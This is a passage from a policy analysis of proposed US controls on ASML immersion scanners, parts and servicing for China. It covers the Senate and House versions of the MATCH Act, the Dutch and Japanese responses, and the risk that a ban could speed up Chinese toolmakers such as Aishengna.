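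The projection also depends on Nvidia's growth slowing. If Nvidia's output grew by only 25 percent a year after 2028, it would reach about 600 million H100-equivalents in 2036, and China's 90 million would be 15 percent of that. At 50 percent a year, China's share would be under 4 percent, about the same as Huawei's share now. Doubling the number of good dies per wafer would raise these shares to about 30 and 7 percent. A share of 15 or 30 percent would be a major change from today, but China would still produce less computing power than Nvidia, and its individual chips would still be years behind.

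The projection is easier to defend if "the gap" means the capacity to print 7 nm-class wafers, or the difference between what China makes and what its own companies need. China could close either gap without matching Nvidia. Continued imports would also help China's memory makers. Ninety extra machines a year would, within two years, cover the scanner shortage that China's DRAM and logic plans could together cause around 2030, even if most of the machines were never used to make AI logic chips.

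## What would tighter rules on sales, parts and servicing change?

A ban on new immersion scanners would probably have little effect before about 2029, because Chinese chipmakers already own more scanners than they use. Ending ASML's supply of parts and servicing could hurt chipmakers sooner, but nobody knows how well local engineers could keep the scanners running without it. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would ban new scanners, parts and servicing. It would also cut off foreign supplies to Chinese memory makers and toolmakers, and this may matter more for AI chips than the ban on scanners.

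### What the MATCH Act would ban

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is meant to get the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules on chipmaking tools. If they don't do so by a deadline, the US government would have to apply its own rules to their companies. The table compares this bill with the text that a House committee took up in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

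| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion scanners for China | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their affiliates, and all Chinese toolmakers | Advanced Chinese fabs, some other plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers |
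| Expiry | None | After five years |

The committee amended its text before approving it, so the final House wording may differ. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China.

The two versions of the MATCH Act differ on servicing, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls them identical in substance. The bill as first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), told officials to deny service licences, while the committee text only requires a licence. A reporting clause in the committee text also requires officials to review service applications "under the same standard". That could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or it could mean only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike. Officials who preferred the looser reading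 could let ASML continue almost as it does now.

The Senate bill would also ban servicing of immersion scanners anywhere in China, not only in advanced fabs, so a Chinese plant making 28 nm car chips would lose ASML's support.

Both texts bar "applicable items" from covered factories. The term means anything the United States can bring under its export rules, including foreign goods with any American content. It covers materials as well as machines, so it could include Japanese resist, which Chinese fabs can't store for long, if Washington found an American link in its production.

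The Senate bill lists the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM stacks, and covers CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM. Memory limits Huawei's output more than scanners do, so these provisions could reduce Ascend output sooner than a scanner ban would. The House has narrowed its list by dropping a blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

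### How an American rule could reach ASML

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, but the foreign direct product rule lets the United States control a product made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Fedasiuk and Torres point to Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary in California, as one of several American links.

Washington already claims this power over tools bound for certain Chinese fabs, but it exempts the Netherlands, Japan and other allies. The House text lists several ways to reach allied companies, including removing such exemptions and restricting what buyers may do with essential American parts. Under such a restriction, Cymer might be able to supply ASML only for scanners that don't go to China.

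Washington could also use an existing US ban on dealing in goods that the dealer knows were exported illegally. CNAS argues that this ban gives the government a basis for stopping service, because advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained some of their tools in violation of US rules.

A company that defied the rules could face fines, loss of American technology and seizure of assets, according to ChinaTalk. The harshest threats would be awkward to carry out because cutting ASML off from Cymer, for example, would also stop the supply of scanners to fabs in the United States.

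In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison with the chip rules imperfect because European leaders saw the pipeline as a matter of national interest, while the chip rules mainly threaten particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also had years of talks about chipmaking tools, whereas Reagan barely consulted anyone.

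### Where the bill and the governments stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *MATCH Act*). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a republished news item, reported that Senate leaders would include the act in a package of amendments. The House passed its defence bill that month, mostly along party lines, while Senate Democrats were holding up the Senate's version over the Iran war (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). By late November the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's defence bill.

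The bill may still miss this year's vote. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026) reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thinks the proposal is too broad and needs changes first, though he still expects enough support for tighter controls. The present Congress ends in early January, so a bill delayed into 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, mainly because its officials want to grant or refuse licences themselves. It formally rejected the bill in November, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*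 (2026).

Japan, like the Netherlands, still lets its companies supply and service Chinese fabs that are closed to American companies. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, recommends trying diplomacy first, then using the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy doesn't succeed soon.

The administration's position is unclear. The AI Action Plan calls for new measures to close gaps in the tool controls, but Washington has made no substantial change to those controls since December 2024. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered European complaints by describing the MATCH Act as Congress's initiative. This may suit the White House, since American negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had limited their options, as ChinaTalk suggests.

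### What each measure would touch, and how soon

The dates below follow from the estimates of fleet size, wear and demand given earlier. They are rough, especially for parts and servicing.

| Measure | What it touches | When China would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new immersion scanners | Growth of the fleet, mainly for memory and ordinary chips | About 2029 or 2030 |
| Ban on parts | Running scanners, lasers first | A few months to three years, depending on stored parts |
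| Ban on servicing | Installation of stored scanners, then accuracy | At once for installation, a year or more for accuracy |
| Limits set by machine performance | New sales, whoever the buyer is | Same as a sales ban |

A ban on sales of chipmaking tools acts slowly because China has stockpiled them. It would hurt most around 2030, when China's goals for memory and advanced logic could together require more tools than it has now.

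The deadlines for allies would also give Chinese buyers time to order more. At the 2024 and 2025 pace of about 90 scanners a year, they could receive 37 machines in the Senate's 150 days, or 74 if the House deadline were extended to the full 300 days. Under both bills, officials would have to report how they are preventing stockpiling before they could extend the deadline. But prevention would depend mostly on the Dutch government refusing licences.

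A parts ban would work faster but be easier to get around. Washington can directly control exports from Cymer, which makes many of the lasers, but Gigaphoton, another supplier, is Japanese, and ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement. ChinaTalk also finds the bill unclear on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers to a Chinese fab after ASML had left.

The effect of servicing limits is even harder to predict. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their Chinese service engineers locally, and the industry often uses subcontractors. These workers would still be in China if their employers withdrew, and Chinese fabs could hire them at higher pay. ChinaTalk therefore expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, though the fabs would most miss the specialists ASML sends from abroad for some jobs.

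In their proposals for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres recommend performance limits that judge a scanner by its aperture, overlay and wavelength instead of the buyer's account of what it will make. The Dutch licence rules already sort immersion scanners by overlay, but officials don't refuse every application. A performance limit would therefore matter only if it came with a policy of denying licences, which Fedasiuk and Torres also recommend.

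They add that such a limit would still allow sales of scanners that can't do advanced work even after refurbishment. Few immersion scanners fit that description, because the common models all print about equally fine lines and independent engineers can improve the overlay of older ones. A strict limit would therefore come close to a ban on all immersion scanners and do the same harm to Chinese makers of 28 nm chips.

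### The case for acting now

Supporters of tighter rules argue that China can make up for weak chips by using large numbers of them. CNAS adds that cheap Chinese accelerators could take foreign customers from American companies. Fedasiuk and Torres want sales, servicing and machine performance addressed together, because a ban on new scanners alone would leave several hundred existing ones running indefinitely. The Center for Technology and Statecraft emphasizes stopping new purchases more.

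These arguments are stronger on the fleet's long-term growth than on how quickly a ban would hurt Huawei. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, writes that ending service could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. This would take something like the worst case in the earlier projections, and even then, until about 2032, a quarter of the fleet could print the output forecast for SMIC in 2027. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That might have been true in 2015, but China already has the tools.

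Supporters have a better point about fairness between allies. Matching rules would end the advantage that ASML and Tokyo Electron have over American toolmakers in advanced Chinese fabs, even if they had little effect on SMIC. The cost would fall mostly on the allies. 葉 reports a JP Morgan estimate that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute accept that China would probably retaliate.

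### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmakers?

ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up the growth of China's own equipment industry, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a reason to say this because it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, but the argument has independent support.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how the controls brought Chinese toolmakers the customers that subsidies hadn't. Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, but chipmakers mostly avoided local tools until the controls tightened. The domestic share of the market then more than doubled, as the threat of losing foreign suppliers persuaded chipmakers to help develop local ones.

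CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and that new restrictions won't change that goal. Both accounts can be right, since Beijing's goal is old but chipmakers' willingness to buy Chinese tools is fairly new. CSIS's figures can't show how much of the increase the controls caused, because Chinese tools were also improving and Beijing was pressing chipmakers to buy them.

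Chinese toolmakers' market share is more than twice as high in etching and deposition, where American companies had to abandon advanced Chinese fabs, as in lithography, where ASML kept selling. This is some further evidence that foreign supply holds back local rivals, although scanners are also much harder to build. EUV is a counterexample, because seven years of the Dutch ban have not given China a working EUV production line.

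A scanner ban would also create less new demand for Chinese-made scanners, because Chinese chipmakers are already taking Aishengna's first immersion scanners while ASML is still selling in China.

Unlike earlier controls, both versions of the MATCH Act cover every Chinese toolmaker, which weakens ASML's argument. They would try to stop foreign parts from reaching Aishengna, which gets many of its critical components from Japan. Ball complained that American and allied firms could still sell China some parts even for EUV machines. If Japan cooperated, the bill might slow Chinese scanner production for several years but also encourage more investment in it.

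A rough calculation of the speed-up needed compares the fleet at the end of 2032 with and without ASML's service, and assumes that a Chinese scanner does half the work of an ASML one.

| Scanners lost each year without service | ASML scanners missing by the end of 2032 | Chinese scanners needed each year to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 27 |
| 15% | 94 | 51 |
| 30% | 174 | 78 |

The last column includes the 20 scanners a year that Aishengna might build anyway, based on its plan for 2027. Chinese toolmakers could plausibly make up the difference only if local engineers kept most of the fleet running, and then the ban would have achieved little. The speed-up argument is therefore a weak reason to expect a successful service ban to backfire within a few years. It is a better reason to doubt that the benefits would last into the late 2030s, when a larger Chinese industry might supply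 scanners that no foreign government could withhold.

### Would ASML's departure hand over its machines?

@lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer who runs the site LithoWar, makes a different argument against ending service. The immersion scanners in China contain much of ASML's best technology, and ASML's staff look after them. If ASML had to leave, Aishengna could service the scanners and take them apart piece by piece. It could also gain access to the scanner data that ASML uses to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein thinks this would let China build the scanners it can't buy, making the controls irrelevant.

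Chinese fabs own their machines and can dismantle them whenever they like, and independent engineers already replace stages, sensors and optical parts. But ASML's servicing gives the fabs a commercial reason to be careful, because a company that handed a scanner to an ASML competitor could lose support for all its others. A service ban would remove that reason.

The claim about data is harder to judge. If ASML's software keeps the fabs from seeing the data today, it would still do so after ASML left. Chinese engineers would have plenty of time and full physical access to try to get past it, and no service contract to lose. But @lithos_graphein doesn't show that they could, or that the data would make up for missing lenses and suppliers.

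ChinaTalk's account of ASML's local staff supports @lithos_graphein's view more than the data argument does. Engineers who had lost their jobs at ASML could take years of experience to a Chinese toolmaker. CNAS instead expects that China's few lithography specialists would have to choose between keeping old scanners running and developing new ones. CNAS is probably right about the first few years, when the failing scanners would need every available specialist. Over a decade, though, people who had rebuilt hundreds of ASML scanners would learn a great deal about how to make them.

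@lithos_graphein's best evidence is that advanced fabs still won't adopt Nikon's immersion scanners, which are said to be as good as ASML's. If chipmakers won't switch to an established Japanese company, they are even less likely to choose a Chinese newcomer like Aishengna while ASML remains available. Continued sales of some scanners would then keep Aishengna from getting the production experience it needs. The argument is weaker because Beijing can order chipmakers to buy Chinese tools, which no government has done for Nikon.

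As a compromise under the House's licensing rule, officials could let ASML keep servicing 28 nm and memory lines, which would keep its staff and software in place, and refuse service at 7 nm-class fabs. But advanced lines need few scanners, so SMIC could replace worn machines with freshly serviced ones from its older lines. The bill would require a licence for such a move, and ASML's tracking of each scanner might reveal it, but only if ASML's engineers were still there.
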